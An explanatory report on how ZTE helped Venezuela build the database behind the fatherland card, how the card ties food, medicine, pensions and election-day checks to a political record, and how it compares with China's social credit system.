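# ZTE and Venezuela's fatherland card database

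## What is Venezuela's fatherland card, and what did ZTE build for it?

On 14 November 2018, Reuters reported that ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment, had helped Venezuela build the database behind the *carnet de la patria*, or fatherland card. The card is an identity document with a QR code. President Nicolás Maduro's government introduced it in December 2016 and came to require it for food boxes, medicine, pensions and subsidised fuel. Some English sources call it the homeland card, and the online platform and database behind it are called the Patria System.

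Later accounts of ZTE's role rely heavily on Angus Berwick's Reuters investigation, *How ZTE helps Venezuela create China-style social control*. Many readers know it from an edited reprint in the Taipei Times, where "last year" means 2017. Berwick described a database that holds cardholders' personal, medical and political details, including whether they voted. On election day, party workers scan cards at kiosks called red points near polling stations. Critics saw this as an export of China's social credit system, the government programmes that reward and punish conduct.

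US forces removed Maduro on 3 January 2026, and Delcy Rodríguez took over as acting president. *Watch the Watchers* (Azpúrua and Puyosa, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and a Venezuelan digital rights group, found that the surveillance systems kept running. *Venezuela's Digital Repression and Surveillance System* (Puyosa and Azpúrua, 2026), a July 2026 memo to the US Congress, puts the Patria System's registered users at about 20 million, roughly 90% of the country's adults.

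### The card's beginnings

The card came out of an economic collapse. Oil prices fell, Venezuela went into recession and then hyperinflation, food and medicine ran short, and growing numbers of people left. In 2016 the government began distributing packages of subsidised food through neighbourhood committees called CLAP, the Spanish initials for "local committees for supply and production". Venezuelans also call the packages CLAP. By early 2018 nearly 90% of residents received them, according to a study by Andrés Bello Catholic University and two other universities.

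Maduro presented the card as a way to organise this kind of help. When registration centres opened in January 2017, the site In Venezuela (2017) reported that the card would combine housing, subsidised food and social security benefits, and would double as a debit card for state supermarkets. Maduro also called it a tool against corruption. Some people in the queues knew less than this. Caracas Chronicles' *In the Carnet de la Patria we trust* (2017) described a crowd in central Caracas where one woman had been waiting since five in the morning and nobody in the line had received a card by half past eleven.

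The card launched on 18 December 2016, and nearly 13 million people had registered by May 2017, according to LatinAmerican Post's *The Venezuelan ID*. Some summaries give the impression that it began in 2018. Privacy International's *Venezuela hires Chinese telco ZTE to implement ID database*, for example, reports that Venezuela was rolling it out "by 2018". Berwick's statement that the country was rolling out the card ten years after a trip to China makes this mistake easy. The list of things Venezuelans could not get without the card did grow in 2018.

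### From Shenzhen to the QR code

Venezuela's government wanted a better identity card before the food crisis began. Hugo Chávez, who became president in 1999, wanted to give papers to the millions of Venezuelans who lacked the documents to vote or open a bank account. His government issued many, but they were fragile and easy to forge. In a 2007 report, the Justice Ministry recommended a card with a microchip.

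In April 2008 Chávez sent ministry officials to Shenzhen, the Chinese city where ZTE has its headquarters, to study China's national identity card. Anthony Daquin, a member of the delegation and then the ministry's top adviser on information security, told Reuters that the visitors learned at ZTE how a government could combine smart cards with very large databases to track a citizen's finances, medical history and voting activity. "What we saw in China changed everything," he said. The ministry had already come up with the idea of a chip card, but Daquin traces the ambition to collect data with it to the Shenzhen visit.

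Instead of buying from ZTE, Venezuela turned to Cuba, its closest ally, and in June 2008 agreed to pay a Cuban state company $172 million to develop six million cards with RFID chips, which can be read by radio. Daquin said he grew uneasy about privacy in 2009 and told officials, including Vladimir Padrino, a general who later became defence minister. On 12 November that year, by his account, six armed men in intelligence service uniforms met him at his bakery in Caracas, forced him to drive out of the city, beat him with pistols off a back road and demanded $100,000. He paid, and that evening booked a flight to the United States for his family. The Cuban contract then made no progress, another former adviser told Reuters.

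The project revived seven years later, in 2016, when the government hired Soltein, a company based in Mexico, to design an online platform for tracking CLAP food packages. The card database grew from that platform. Soltein's directors were mostly former employees of the Cuban state, according to their LinkedIn profiles. A person who answered the company's listed phone number denied that it had worked on the card system, and a woman at its registered address in Cancún said she had never heard of the company.

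People involved in the project told Reuters that once officials could see who received food, they wanted to know more about the recipients, so they went back to ZTE. The company was by then well established in Venezuela. *Zhongxing New Telecommunications Equipment Co., Ltd (ZTE)*, a profile by Fundación Andrés Bello, a Bogotá research centre on China and Latin America, dates ZTE's Venezuelan subsidiary to 2005 and describes a joint venture with the state that began making phones in 2009. ZTE had also become a main partner of Cantv, the state telecom company. Cantv was short of investment, and ZTE took on projects that Cantv would once have done itself.

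In 2008, ZTE showed visiting Venezuelans cards with RFID chips and cards with QR codes. The government dropped RFID for the new card because the location-tracking technology cost too much, according to people familiar with the effort. The Cuban contract works out at about $29 a card and ZTE's QR codes cost less than $3 per account, which gives some idea of the price difference, though the two figures may not cover the same work.

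The choice between an RFID chip and a QR code affects how the card can be tracked. A radio reader can pick up an RFID chip without the holder taking the card out, so a network of readers could log where the card goes. A QR code is a printed pattern that encodes a string of characters and sends nothing itself. When someone scans it with a camera, the scanning device sends the characters to a server, which finds the matching account. Berwick was summarizing this process when he wrote that the card "transmits data about cardholders" to servers. A scan can leave a record of where and when it took place.

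The card is not known to be biometric. Global Voices' *Venezuelans shudder at news of biometric ID deal with Chinese tech giant* (2018) cited Reuters as reporting that ZTE was to develop a "national biometric identification system", but Berwick did not report any fingerprints, iris scans or face recognition in the card project. Global Voices itself describes the card as having personal data, a photograph and a QR code. The photograph could be used for face recognition, but that would be a further step, and neither account gives evidence of it.

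### The hack and the contract

Maduro held up one of the new cards on television in December 2016, thanked China for unspecified support, and said everybody must get one. At this stage ZTE's codes pointed to accounts on Soltein's platform, and the data had not yet moved to ZTE's servers.

In May 2017 TeamHDP, a group of anonymous anti-Maduro activists, broke into the database. Their leader told Reuters by text message that the hack had been "extremely simple". The group took screenshots of user accounts and deleted the accounts of several officials, including the president. According to Packt Hub's summary of the investigation, Maduro later scanned his card on television and got the error message "This person doesn't exist". A Cantv manager who later worked on the move to ZTE's servers confirmed details of the breach, and people familiar with the database told Reuters that the screenshots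 looked authentic.

The screenshots are limited evidence about ZTE's work because the hack happened before ZTE rebuilt the system. They show accounts on Soltein's platform, which already included details such as attendance at events of the ruling United Socialist Party of Venezuela (PSUV). The government was therefore already recording political activity, and ZTE's later work gave it more capacity and better security for doing so.

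Soon after the break-in, Maduro signed a $70 million contract with Cantv and a state bank. It covered "national security" projects and referred to "imperialist and unpatriotic factions". The projects included a centralised fatherland database and a mobile app for payments linked to the card, such as the price of a food box. A related contract assigned both to ZTE. In July 2017 Soltein transferred ownership of the card data to Cantv, and about a dozen ZTE developers started work on the database.

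The $70 million contract covered several projects, and Reuters found no figure for ZTE's share, although Fundación Andrés Bello writes that Venezuela hired ZTE for the full sum. According to the contract, only an undisclosed portion of the money was to come from the China-Venezuela Joint Fund, a lending arrangement between the two governments. AidData's *China funds USD 70 million Fatherland Cards program*, an entry in a database of Chinese state finance, attributes the whole amount to the fund. AidData's staff add that they took the figure from Reuters and could not verify it. Their entry also dates the handover of the data to Cantv to 2016, while the project documents that Reuters saw put it in 2017.

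It is also unclear when ZTE signed. Global Voices cites Fiorella Perfetto of the news outlet Caraota Digital, who dates contracts between Cantv and ZTE to February 2017, three months before the hack that supposedly prompted the deal. Diálogo Américas, a magazine of the US military's Southern Command, quotes a Venezuelan sociology professor who counts the card among 22 agreements that Venezuela and China signed that month. El Inversor Energético lists telephony among the sectors in a package of 22 agreements. In a February 2017 press release, the Venezuelan government credited ZTE with helping to "fortify" the card's database. Reuters described this passing reference as the only official disclosure of the company's involvement.

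There were most likely two agreements. ZTE had developed the QR codes for a card already in circulation, so a February 2017 deal with Cantv would fit with work it was already doing. The order for a new centralised database came after the hack, when the old one had publicly failed. This is an inference from the sequence of events, because none of these accounts gives the terms of the February deal. But two agreements would resolve the contradiction between the accounts, and would mean that ZTE was involved before the $70 million contract.

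### What ZTE supplied

ZTE's known contributions rest on different kinds of evidence, and some are firmer than others.

| What ZTE supplied | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| QR codes, at under $3 per account | Before or around the launch in December 2016 | People familiar with the project |
| Servers for the database | In use after the 2017 hack | ZTE's head in Venezuela, on the record; Cantv employees |
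| Data storage units built by the US company Dell | After the July 2017 transfer | One ZTE document |
| Work on the database's capacity and security by about a dozen developers | From July 2017 | Current and former Cantv employees |
| A mobile payment app | Still in development in November 2018 | Contract; ZTE's head in Venezuela |

AidData records a memorandum of 14 September 2018 in which Cantv and ZTE agreed to add electronic payment to the card system, so that holders could pay bills and bus fares from a "mobile wallet". Fundación Andrés Bello lists a 2018 agreement between the two companies on a second phase of card payments, along with an expansion of Cantv's networks.

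The government, not ZTE, printed the cards and linked ZTE's codes to Soltein's database. The false claim that ZTE made the cards spread within days of the Reuters report. Dissent (2018), in the blog post *Venezuela is rolling out a new ID card manufactured in China*, credits ZTE with manufacturing them, and LatinAmerican Post says the company helped. ZTE took over a working database that already had millions of people in it, and made it larger and harder to break into. Azpúrua and Puyosa fairly give the company a "central role" in developing the database, but they write in their memo to Congress that ZTE "built" the Patria System's data platform, which leaves out Soltein's work.

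Dell spokeswoman Lauren Lee told Reuters that ZTE was a client in China but that Dell did not sell equipment to ZTE in Venezuela, and that a review had found no sale to Cantv. Her statement and the ZTE document could both be accurate, because ZTE could have bought the storage units elsewhere and shipped them to Venezuela. Reuters did not establish how the units reached Caracas, a question that bears on US export law.

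Su Qingfeng, the head of ZTE's Venezuelan unit, confirmed in a telephone interview that the company had sold the servers and was developing the payment app. He said that ZTE had broken no Chinese or local laws and had no role in how Venezuela collects or uses the data. "We don't support the government," he said. "We are just developing our market." In an earlier call, in September 2018, he confirmed the card deal with Cantv and then declined to answer further questions.

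Su's denial is hard to test. Four current and former Cantv employees told Reuters that a ZTE team worked inside the special Cantv unit that manages the database. People who expand and secure a database usually have some access to its contents, so ZTE was closer to the data than a company that only delivers servers. Still, Reuters reported no instance of ZTE staff choosing what to record about citizens or deciding who received benefits. According to the published evidence, ZTE built and maintained the system, and Venezuelan officials ran it.

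### How solid the account is

Berwick and his colleagues reviewed confidential contracts and internal government documents, and interviewed dozens of current and former employees of ZTE, Cantv and the Venezuelan government. The best-supported parts of the story are those backed by documents: the Cuban contract, the hiring of Soltein, the $70 million contract and the assignment of two of its projects to ZTE, and the transfer of the data in July 2017. Reuters relied on unnamed people for the reasons behind decisions, such as the choice of QR codes over RFID, and their statements are hard to check. Several of them worked for a state company under a government that jails its critics, which explains their anonymity.

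The story of the card's Chinese inspiration depends heavily on Daquin's testimony. Documents corroborate his position at the ministry, people familiar with his work confirmed that he was involved in the card project, and Reuters says its other interviews supported the outlines of his account of the project's origins. The evidence for the abduction is thinner. His brother Guy, who also lives in the United States, confirmed his account, but Reuters cites no independent eyewitness or record of the attack. The evidence for what ZTE did from 2016 onwards does not depend on that part of his account, or on his view of what his superiors wanted from the Shenzhen trip.

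Few officials have commented. The Venezuelan government did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment on the article, and its spokespeople had no comment on Daquin's story. The defence ministry, which Padrino headed by then, did not reply either. Cantv's spokeswoman declined to comment, and its president, Manuel Fernández, did not answer messages. China's Justice Ministry and its embassy in Caracas did not respond, and Cuban officials did not answer questions about the 2008 contract. ZTE declined to discuss the finances of its Venezuelan business, so its share of the $70 million remains unknown.

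## What does the database record, and how are food, medicine and voting tied to it?

A Venezuelan's file in the Patria System starts at enrolment. Cardholders and local human rights groups told Reuters that administrators asked about income, political activities and social media profiles before issuing a card. In the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Venezuela*, an early 2022 research note for refugee cases, the director of a doctoral programme at Andrés Bello Catholic University lists questions about illnesses, benefits already received and participation in elections. By then the government had stopped issuing physical cards for lack of supplies, and people could also enrol online without one. The director thought this had brought in more people who disliked the government, because they no longer had to show the card to officials.

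The file grows as people use the system. Some health data comes from using the card, and press reports collected by the Canadian board describe households paying for their CLAP boxes through the card from May 2017. Azpúrua and Puyosa found that people must also update their details and answer surveys about their finances and consumption habits to stay eligible for benefits and improve their chances of a payment. The government does not publish clear criteria for who gets what, so users cannot tell which unanswered survey might lose them a payment.

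The Patria System also exchanges data with the national transport institute and the social security institute, so officials can check and update a person's details without asking them. An internal Cantv presentation from 2017 described sending information from the database to ministries to help them "generate statistics and take decisions".

| What the system holds | Basis |
|---|---|
| Phone number, email, home address, attendance at PSUV events, whether the person has a pet | Screenshots from the May 2017 hack |
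| Birthday, family, job and income, property, medical history, state benefits, social media presence, party membership, whether the person voted | Card system employees and screenshots; Reuters does not say which source supports which item |
| Relatives, bank and cryptocurrency transactions, health workers who treated the user, contacts in CLAP and communal councils, people who borrow the user's vehicle | Azpúrua and Puyosa's 2026 study |

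A welfare agency could have ordinary reasons to ask about income, illness and family, but why it would need to know about party membership or attendance at party events is much less clear.

### People who never registered

Much of the data the platform collects is about people other than the cardholder. Someone who refuses to enrol can still appear in the system as a cardholder's sister, as the recipient of a bank transfer or as the doctor who treated a patient. Users could also enter friends and acquaintances under "Return to the Homeland", an operation for migrants coming back to Venezuela. Azpúrua and Puyosa found no step where the platform checks that these people consented to the use of their data, and no accessible data protection policy. In May 2026, an interviewee named Amaya told the European Union's asylum agency, the EUAA, that some people who never registered are in the system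 because a relative or acquaintance listed them.

Records like these would let an administrator map who knows whom. Azpúrua and Puyosa analysed the Patria app and interviewed technology experts and people who had experienced surveillance. They say the design makes such mapping possible, but they do not describe a case in which officials used it to find somebody.

They also found that the platform's web domain is registered in the PSUV's name. A domain registration identifies the holder of a web address, who may not be the one running the servers behind it. Cantv managed the database in 2018, and the EUAA reports that the Patria Foundation, under the vice-president's office, manages the platform. Still, Venezuelans apply for state benefits at a web address that belongs to the ruling party. They use one of the system's apps, veQR, to register their card, apply for cash payments and sign up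 for CLAP food. The government has also used the app to register participants for ruling-party rallies.

### What people lose without the card

In August 2018, retirees protested outside social security offices because the rule requiring the card for benefits limited their access to pensions. Benito Urrea, a 76-year-old diabetic in Caracas, told Reuters that a state doctor had refused him an insulin prescription and called him "right wing" because he had not enrolled. Reuters could not reach the doctor, so this account comes only from Urrea.

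People outside the Patria System have sometimes received smaller benefits rather than none. El País reported in April 2021 that pensioners outside the system received 1.8 million bolivars, about five Canadian dollars, while those inside it received 3 million. Having the card did not guarantee benefits. Several people with chronic illnesses told the news site Infobae in 2018 that they had shown their cards and been promised subsidised medicine but never received it.

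In April 2021 Venezuelans could get Covid-19 vaccines only through Patria, according to reports in the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's note, although the health ministry opened a separate platform in May. Later that month 40 medical and academic organisations wrote to the UN human rights office that staff at a hospital in Valencia had turned people away because they were not registered. Convite, a charity for older people, estimated that about 10% of Venezuelans were not on Patria, some by choice and others because they had no mobile phone or coverage.

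State workers are the least able to refuse the card. More than a dozen told Reuters in 2018 that they faced particular pressure to enrol, and from March 2021 the government paid public-sector salaries through Patria. Infobae reported in 2019 that a National Guard lieutenant had received a prison sentence of almost five years for offences that included breaking his card in public.

In 2017 a legislative commission led by Mariela Magallanes, an opposition lawmaker, concluded that the government was depriving some citizens of CLAP food boxes because they had no card. Reuters gave no figure for how many. In 2019 the UN human rights office found that local structures of the governing parties, rather than state institutions, ran the programmes tied to the card and decided who benefited. People it interviewed said these structures monitored beneficiaries' political activity. The government replied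 that state institutions chose beneficiaries "without discrimination". In 2021 the UN office was still receiving reports of officials denying people food, allegedly for criticising the government.

### Does the food go only to government supporters?

If only government supporters receive CLAP food boxes, then most Venezuelan households must support the government. According to the *Encuesta Nacional sobre Condiciones de Vida 2025* (2026) from Andrés Bello Catholic University (UCAB), 81.7% of households, or about 7.6 million, received the boxes. The share was 63% among households classed as not poor, 84% among the poor and 87% among the extremely poor. Even in the richest tenth, 61% got them. UCAB runs this national survey of living conditions, known as Encovi, because official statistics are so scarce. It sampled 11,352 households between March and June 2025.

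These figures show that the boxes don't go only to loyalists. They also suggest that need has a limited effect on who gets one, since the poorest tenth was slightly less likely to receive a box than the middle of the income scale. Cash payments through the system favour the better-off more clearly. Among households that received them, the non-poor got about $53 on average and the extremely poor got $26. UCAB links this to the government's practice of paying public employees partly in bonuses.

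Encovi does not break its results down by political views or by who has a card, so it cannot show whether the government punishes opponents. About 1.7 million households, or 18%, received no box. Some probably did not want one, and others may live where deliveries fail. Some people go without the card and its benefits because they distrust the government, according to Access Now's *Open letter on technology-enabled political violence in Venezuela*. An analyst at the International Crisis Group told the Canadian board that generally only people who are not in the greatest need can make this choice. Any households that local officials cut off for political reasons would also be counted in the 18%, and the survey data do not distinguish them from the rest.

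The food programme's wide coverage lets officials threaten more people, because only households that receive boxes from the state can lose them. The programme reaches four-fifths of households. Only a third of recipient households got a box monthly in 2025, and more than half waited two or three months, so a family whose box is late may not know whether a transport problem or the local committee is to blame. Azpúrua and Puyosa describe the case of Marggie Orozco, a 65-year-old doctor whose community council members threatened to exclude her from social benefits. They later reported her, and she received a 30-year prison sentence for a WhatsApp voice message that criticised the government.

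Surveys disagree about how many households receive CLAP food boxes. Provea's *Derecho a la alimentación* (2026), a report by a Venezuelan human rights group, cites the survey project HumVenezuela, which found that access to CLAP fell from 54.5% of households in 2024 to 39.5% in 2025. Encovi also found a decline, but its figure for 2024 was 88.9%. A question about recent or regular deliveries would produce a lower number than one about receiving boxes at all, which may explain part of the gap, though hardly all of it. If HumVenezuela is right, most households went without CLAP in 2025, and selective exclusion could be much more widespread than Encovi suggests.

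### A cardholder on election day

Maduro stood for re-election on 20 May 2018, after banning several opposition parties. Before the vote, PSUV officials urged people to be "grateful" for what they had received through the card, and Maduro promised a "fatherland prize" to those who registered at a red point.

A cardholder who took up the offer first went to the kiosk near her polling station, where a party worker scanned her QR code or typed her identity details into a party database. The scan recorded that she had turned up. She then voted inside the polling station, on equipment that did not read the card. Several cardholders told Reuters that they later received text messages thanking them for supporting Maduro, and its reporters saw one of these messages. Cardholders and people familiar with the system said that no one received the prize.

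Azpúrua and Puyosa explain that the ruling party, the PSUV, uses card scans on election day to find benefit recipients who have not appeared, and calls them to vote while the polls are still open. After the election, those who voted may get a one-off bonus, and those who stayed away may be refused benefits.

Current and former Cantv employees told Reuters that the system records whether a person voted, not how. This fits with how the card works, since its QR code has no connection to the ballot. The turnout record could also be wrong, because someone could scan her card and go home without voting, or vote without visiting the kiosk. The text message thanking a voter was not based on her choice, and an opposition voter who scanned her card presumably got the same one.

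Many voters were less sure of this, and officials encouraged their doubts. A food committee organiser in the city of Barinas told Reuters that government managers had instructed her and her colleagues to say that votes could be tracked. "We'll find out if you voted for or against," she told recipients. In earlier elections, some voters had to leave their cards at the red point and collect them after voting. A record of turnout alone can only push people to vote, but someone who depends on the food box may also change her vote if she thinks there is even a small chance that officials can see it.

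Red points were in use before the 2018 election, although Azpúrua and Puyosa date them to that year. Maduro told cardholders to register at these party stalls when they voted for the Constituent Assembly in 2017, and the stalls operated at the regional elections that October. Caracas Chronicles' *No Food for You… If You Don't Vote for Us* (2018) quotes a press report on the December 2017 municipal elections that describes a red tent and the party's efforts to get likely supporters to the polls in Caracas and the state of Zulia.

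The news site Efecto Cocuyo reported that at the 2020 elections, community leaders tied to the party took many people's cards and returned them only after the owners had voted under supervision. Voto Joven, a Venezuelan observer group, reported that 23.3% of its observers saw people using the fatherland card at polling stations instead of the national identity card. That is a share of observers, so it does not show how many voters were affected.

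### Checks on state employees

The government checked more directly on whether its own employees voted. During the May 2018 election, bosses at several offices told employees to send them photos of themselves at the polls when they scanned their cards. After the vote, government offices, including the state bank Banco Bicentenario, sent Cantv lists of employees' names to find out who had voted, according to the Cantv manager who had helped set up the new servers. The bank did not respond to Reuters' questions. Reuters also reviewed a Justice Ministry document that listed state employees who had not voted.

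This is the clearest evidence that officials used turnout records to identify individuals, because the Justice Ministry list is a document and the manager had worked on the database. It is less clear what happened to the people on the lists. State workers feared for their jobs, but Reuters did not report any dismissal it could trace to the database.

### Did the card change election results?

*Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections* (Penfold 2018) is the most detailed attempt to answer this. Michael Penfold, a political scientist in Caracas, studied the regional elections of October 2017, when the government won 18 of 23 states and 54% of the vote during an economic collapse. He compared the results with the 2015 legislative election, which the opposition won in a landslide before the card existed, and adjusted for abstention. He estimated that the opposition lost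 more than 2 million votes, of which about 656,000 went to the government.

Penfold argues that red points and the card explain much of this shift. He suggests that as many as one in three of the opposition voters who took part may have voted for the government under pressure. That ratio comes from dividing 656,000 by 2 million, so it assumes that pressure accounts for every vote that changed sides. He judges other explanations, including ballot stuffing and anger at US sanctions and street protests, too small to account for the whole change, though state-level totals cannot show why any individual switched.

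Penfold's survey evidence has problems too. Electoral experts working for the opposition phoned 1,200 people in the third week of October 2017. Penfold first writes that 31% of opposition supporters held the card and voted for the government, but later gives 31% as the share among opposition voters who used the card. If half of opposition supporters had cards, the second version would mean half as many of them voted for the government as the first.

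Estimates of the card's effect on turnout are also uncertain. The Miami Herald reported that Penfold thought the card might have raised turnout by 10 to 15 percent, based on a comparison between 2015 and later elections. His own paper describes increases of that size in some cities, compared with the previous regional elections. It also cites polling in which 63% of people registered with CLAP said they had voted. Official turnout was about 61%, so on these figures food recipients were hardly more likely to vote than anyone else. More of them favoured the government (60%, compared with 54% nationally), but they were also poorer on average, and Penfold notes that the poorest Venezuelans tended to support it anyway.

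The pressure on voters is well documented, but its effect on results has only been estimated. It was not enough to keep Maduro popular. *How Maduro Stole Venezuela's Vote*, by Corrales and Kronick, recounts how he lost the presidential election of July 2024 and stayed in office. By then the card had been in use for more than seven years. The party may still have gained votes from the system that year, but not enough to win.

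### The system in 2026

In 2018 the government counted as many as 18 million cardholders. It reported about 21 million users of the Patria System in 2021, slightly more than the 20 million or so in the July 2026 memo to Congress. These figures are not directly comparable, because online users need not have a card. The Crisis Group analyst knew of no public database that could be used to check them independently. Registration is a poor measure of support, although the doctoral programme director told the Canadian board that the government used it as one.

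Rodríguez's government has begun using the system to register earthquake victims. Two earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026, and two days later the Patria System opened a special register for people affected by them, state radio reported (Padilla, 2026, *Sistema Patria activa registro para afectados por sismos*). On 1 July Jorge Rodríguez, the president of the National Assembly, asked health workers, police, firefighters and soldiers whose homes were badly damaged or evacuated to enrol in Patria. He promised to take them to hotels in Caracas as soon as they had registered, while the government found them permanent housing (Aray, 2026, *Sistema Patria activa plan de vivienda*).

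A government with so many people already in one system has a practical reason to use it in an emergency. But to get a hotel room, these workers now had to go through the same platform that had recorded party membership and whether people voted. There are no reports so far of officials refusing shelter to someone for being unregistered or for their politics.

The government has since built up a separate list, the Single Housing Register. Housing minister Paola Posani said in August that it had more than 35,000 families and was connected to the systems of various state bodies, according to PSUV's *Más de 35 mil familias se incorporan al Registro Único de Vivienda* (2026). A technical commission is to use the information to allocate homes. By 14 September the register had 45,029 families, more than 16,000 of them willing to move from Caracas or La Guaira to other states, according to the state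 news agency's *Registro Único de Vivienda contabiliza 45.029 familias inscritas* (Corredor, 2026). It is unclear whether the connected systems include the Patria System. If they do, the commission could see applicants' political records when deciding who gets a home.

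## How far does the card resemble China's social credit system?

Berwick linked the card to China's social credit system through the Shenzhen visit and ZTE. In his report, reprinted by the Taipei Times, he wrote that the technology the Venezuelans learned about in 2008 "underpinned what would become" the Chinese system, and that part of this system uses "smart citizen cards" developed by ZTE. He described the system as grading citizens on their behaviour, including their finances and political activity. Citizens could earn discounts on utilities or loans for good behaviour, but bad marks could get them banned from public transport or keep their children out of top schools.

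The Heritage Foundation's *As Maduro's Grip on Venezuela Slips* called the two systems "very similar". Global Voices was more cautious, writing in December 2018 of fears that the alliance with ZTE would bring Venezuela closer to using a score based on political allegiance to decide who gets basic services.

ZTE's software subsidiary signed a contract in December 2014 for a set of projects in the Chinese city of Yinchuan, including a "smart all-in-one card", according to RCR Wireless. But a city can issue a card for payments and services without scoring its residents, so the contract alone doesn't show that ZTE was involved in social credit.

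### What social credit is in China

China has no single national score for its citizens. Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who translates Chinese law, said so in an interview with China Law & Policy (2018) the day before the Reuters report came out. In *Untrustworthy* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), he divides social credit into financial credit reporting, blacklists for people and companies that break the law, and moral education about honesty. He writes that neither the government's founding plan nor any other high-level document mentions a score.

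Part of the confusion comes from Sesame Credit, a commercial programme that an Alibaba subsidiary launched in 2015. It turned people's shopping habits into a three-digit score. According to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, the central bank refused it an official credit licence in 2017, and it remains voluntary.

The harshest penalties for individuals come from the blacklists. The best known is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who refuse to obey a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt. It covers about nine million people, well under 1% of the population, who can lose the right to buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by the German research institute MERICS, found that this list accounted for 70 to 90% of blacklistings in 28 model cities.

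China's social credit system is aimed mainly at companies. Regulators keep files on their permits, penalties and violations, and the central government is still expanding this part of it. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for unified rules on rating companies, partly to help small firms get loans.

Some Chinese cities experimented with scoring residents, but Beijing has since restricted the practice. In 2019 the national planning agency ordered cities to use personal points only for rewards. Rongcheng, the best-known test site, later made its scheme voluntary. *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025), a joint policy document from the Communist Party and the State Council, keeps that limit and forbids local governments from including private information in personal ratings. It also requires any penalty that reduces a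 person's rights to have a basis in law or regulation. A national social credit law was still not in force in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

China's social credit system is less technologically advanced than its reputation suggests. MERICS found that officials relied heavily on human reports and often on little more than Excel worksheets. However, IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reports a Chinese legal scholar's warning that adding artificial intelligence to the system risks creating large-scale surveillance.

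### Does China grade political activity?

At least one Chinese city scores its residents. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford research brief, summarises a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas of a city of one million people that they call Meritown. They analysed its 2019 regulations and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. Every adult starts with 1,000 points, and 389 rules add to or subtract from the total. Top scorers get perks such as cheaper heating, while people at the lowest level face police monitoring.

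Meritown's rules list 71 severe offences that immediately lower a person's grade. A quarter of these are political, the largest share of any type. Two-thirds of the political offences involve petitioning the local government. Petitioning is legal in China, but local officials often discourage it. Only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities have such schemes, and Meritown's tracks more kinds of behaviour than any other. The fieldwork ended in 2022, so the rules may have changed since.

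Officials elsewhere in China have used blacklists for political purposes without any score. In Inner Mongolia, they threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that had introduced a compulsory Mandarin curriculum. Officials in Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient. MERICS, which reports both cases, still concludes that political surveillance is mainly done through other systems, such as the police platforms in Xinjiang.

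Berwick's description therefore combines features of separate programmes. Meritown gives discounts on a utility bill and penalises political acts, but the travel bans come from the courts' blacklist of debtors. Some schools turned away the children of people on that list, but MERICS считает this an overreach by officials beyond the list's purpose. No national grade produces all these effects, and most Chinese citizens live in cities without a scheme like Meritown's.

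### The two systems side by side

| | Patria System | Social credit in China |
|---|---|---|
| What officials record | Income, health, family, party membership, whether a person voted | Mainly debts, court judgments, permits and legal violations; everyday conduct in some cities |
| Score | No documented numerical score | No national score; local scores in some cities |
| What brings a reward or penalty | Registering, answering surveys, scanning the card at elections; staying outside the system | Breaking a law or defying a court; in some cities, acts such as volunteering or petitioning |
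| What people can lose | Food boxes, medicine, pensions, cash payments | Plane and fast-train travel, loans, subsidies, public-sector jobs; small perks in city schemes |
| Who runs it | Cantv in 2018, later the Patria Foundation; the PSUV holds the web domain | Courts, the planning agency, the central bank, dozens of other bodies and local governments |
| Published rules | No clear criteria for benefits | Thousands of public documents, often vague or inconsistent |
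| Appeal | No documented procedure | Online appeals in Meritown; "credit repair" for blacklisted people and companies |

A Venezuelan official who can see that someone belongs to the PSUV, or did not vote, can favour or punish that person without a score, so the lack of one matters less than it may seem. The government does not explain how it selects people for payments, so some internal ranking may exist, but neither the hacked screenshots nor the employees' accounts, as Reuters described them, included one.

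A bigger difference is who gets punished. Chinese officials usually blacklist people for a particular act, such as ignoring a court order, but in Venezuela a person can lose benefits just by not enrolling. Héctor Navarro, a founder of the PSUV and former minister under Chávez, told Reuters that "Venezuelans with the cards now have more rights than those without." Losing benefits can also do more harm than losing access to fast trains, serious as that restriction is, because a household that depends on CLAP could go hungry without its food box.

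Venezuela's system is also more centralised. MERICS found that only 10 to 25% of records from various sectoral blacklists in China reached the central social credit databases. The Patria System puts most Venezuelan adults on one platform, together with political data and access to basic goods. Except that it lacks a score, it is closer to the popular image of social credit than China's system is.

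The card most closely resembles schemes like Meritown's. Venezuela's government has paid cash prizes to cardholders for what it considers civic duties, such as rallying voters, and Meritown awards points for volunteering and government work. Both governments also watch their own employees more closely than other people. Meritown's public servants must earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion, and Venezuelan managers checked whether their staff had voted.

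China's social credit system has formal remedies, but they are limited. *Corporate Reputation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, says a company can apply for "credit repair" to have negative records removed, under new rules that took effect in April 2026. This helps a company that has corrected its behaviour more than one that officials listed by mistake. MERICS judged the safeguards against wrongful penalties underdeveloped, and cited a Chinese newspaper survey in which 83.9% of respondents feared being blacklisted without knowing it.

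### Did China export the model?

Critics quoted by Reuters argued that China uses state-linked companies such as ZTE to export technology that helps friendly governments track, reward and punish citizens. The best evidence for this is Daquin's account of the Shenzhen visit. In 2007 the Justice Ministry wanted a card that was harder to forge, but after the visit, he said, "the new goal was big data". If he is right, what ZTE showed the delegation changed what Venezuela wanted to buy, even though Cuba got the first contract.

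Chinese involvement also went beyond the card. According to a 2015 press release, ZTE was helping to build six emergency response centres to monitor Venezuela's main cities, and current and former employees told Reuters that the company began centralising the government's video surveillance in 2016. The two countries' joint fund was to provide part of the money for the 2017 database contract. This is good evidence that China supplied and helped finance surveillance technology, but weaker evidence that Beijing wanted Venezuela to adopt a particular way of governing.

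The alternative explanation is that Venezuelan officials already wanted political control and bought what they needed from whoever could supply it. They had kept track of opponents well before the Shenzhen trip. In 2004 Luis Tascón, a lawmaker allied with Chávez, published online the names of people who had petitioned for a referendum on removing the president. Many people on the Tascón list, as it became known, later said they had lost state jobs or been refused public services because of it.

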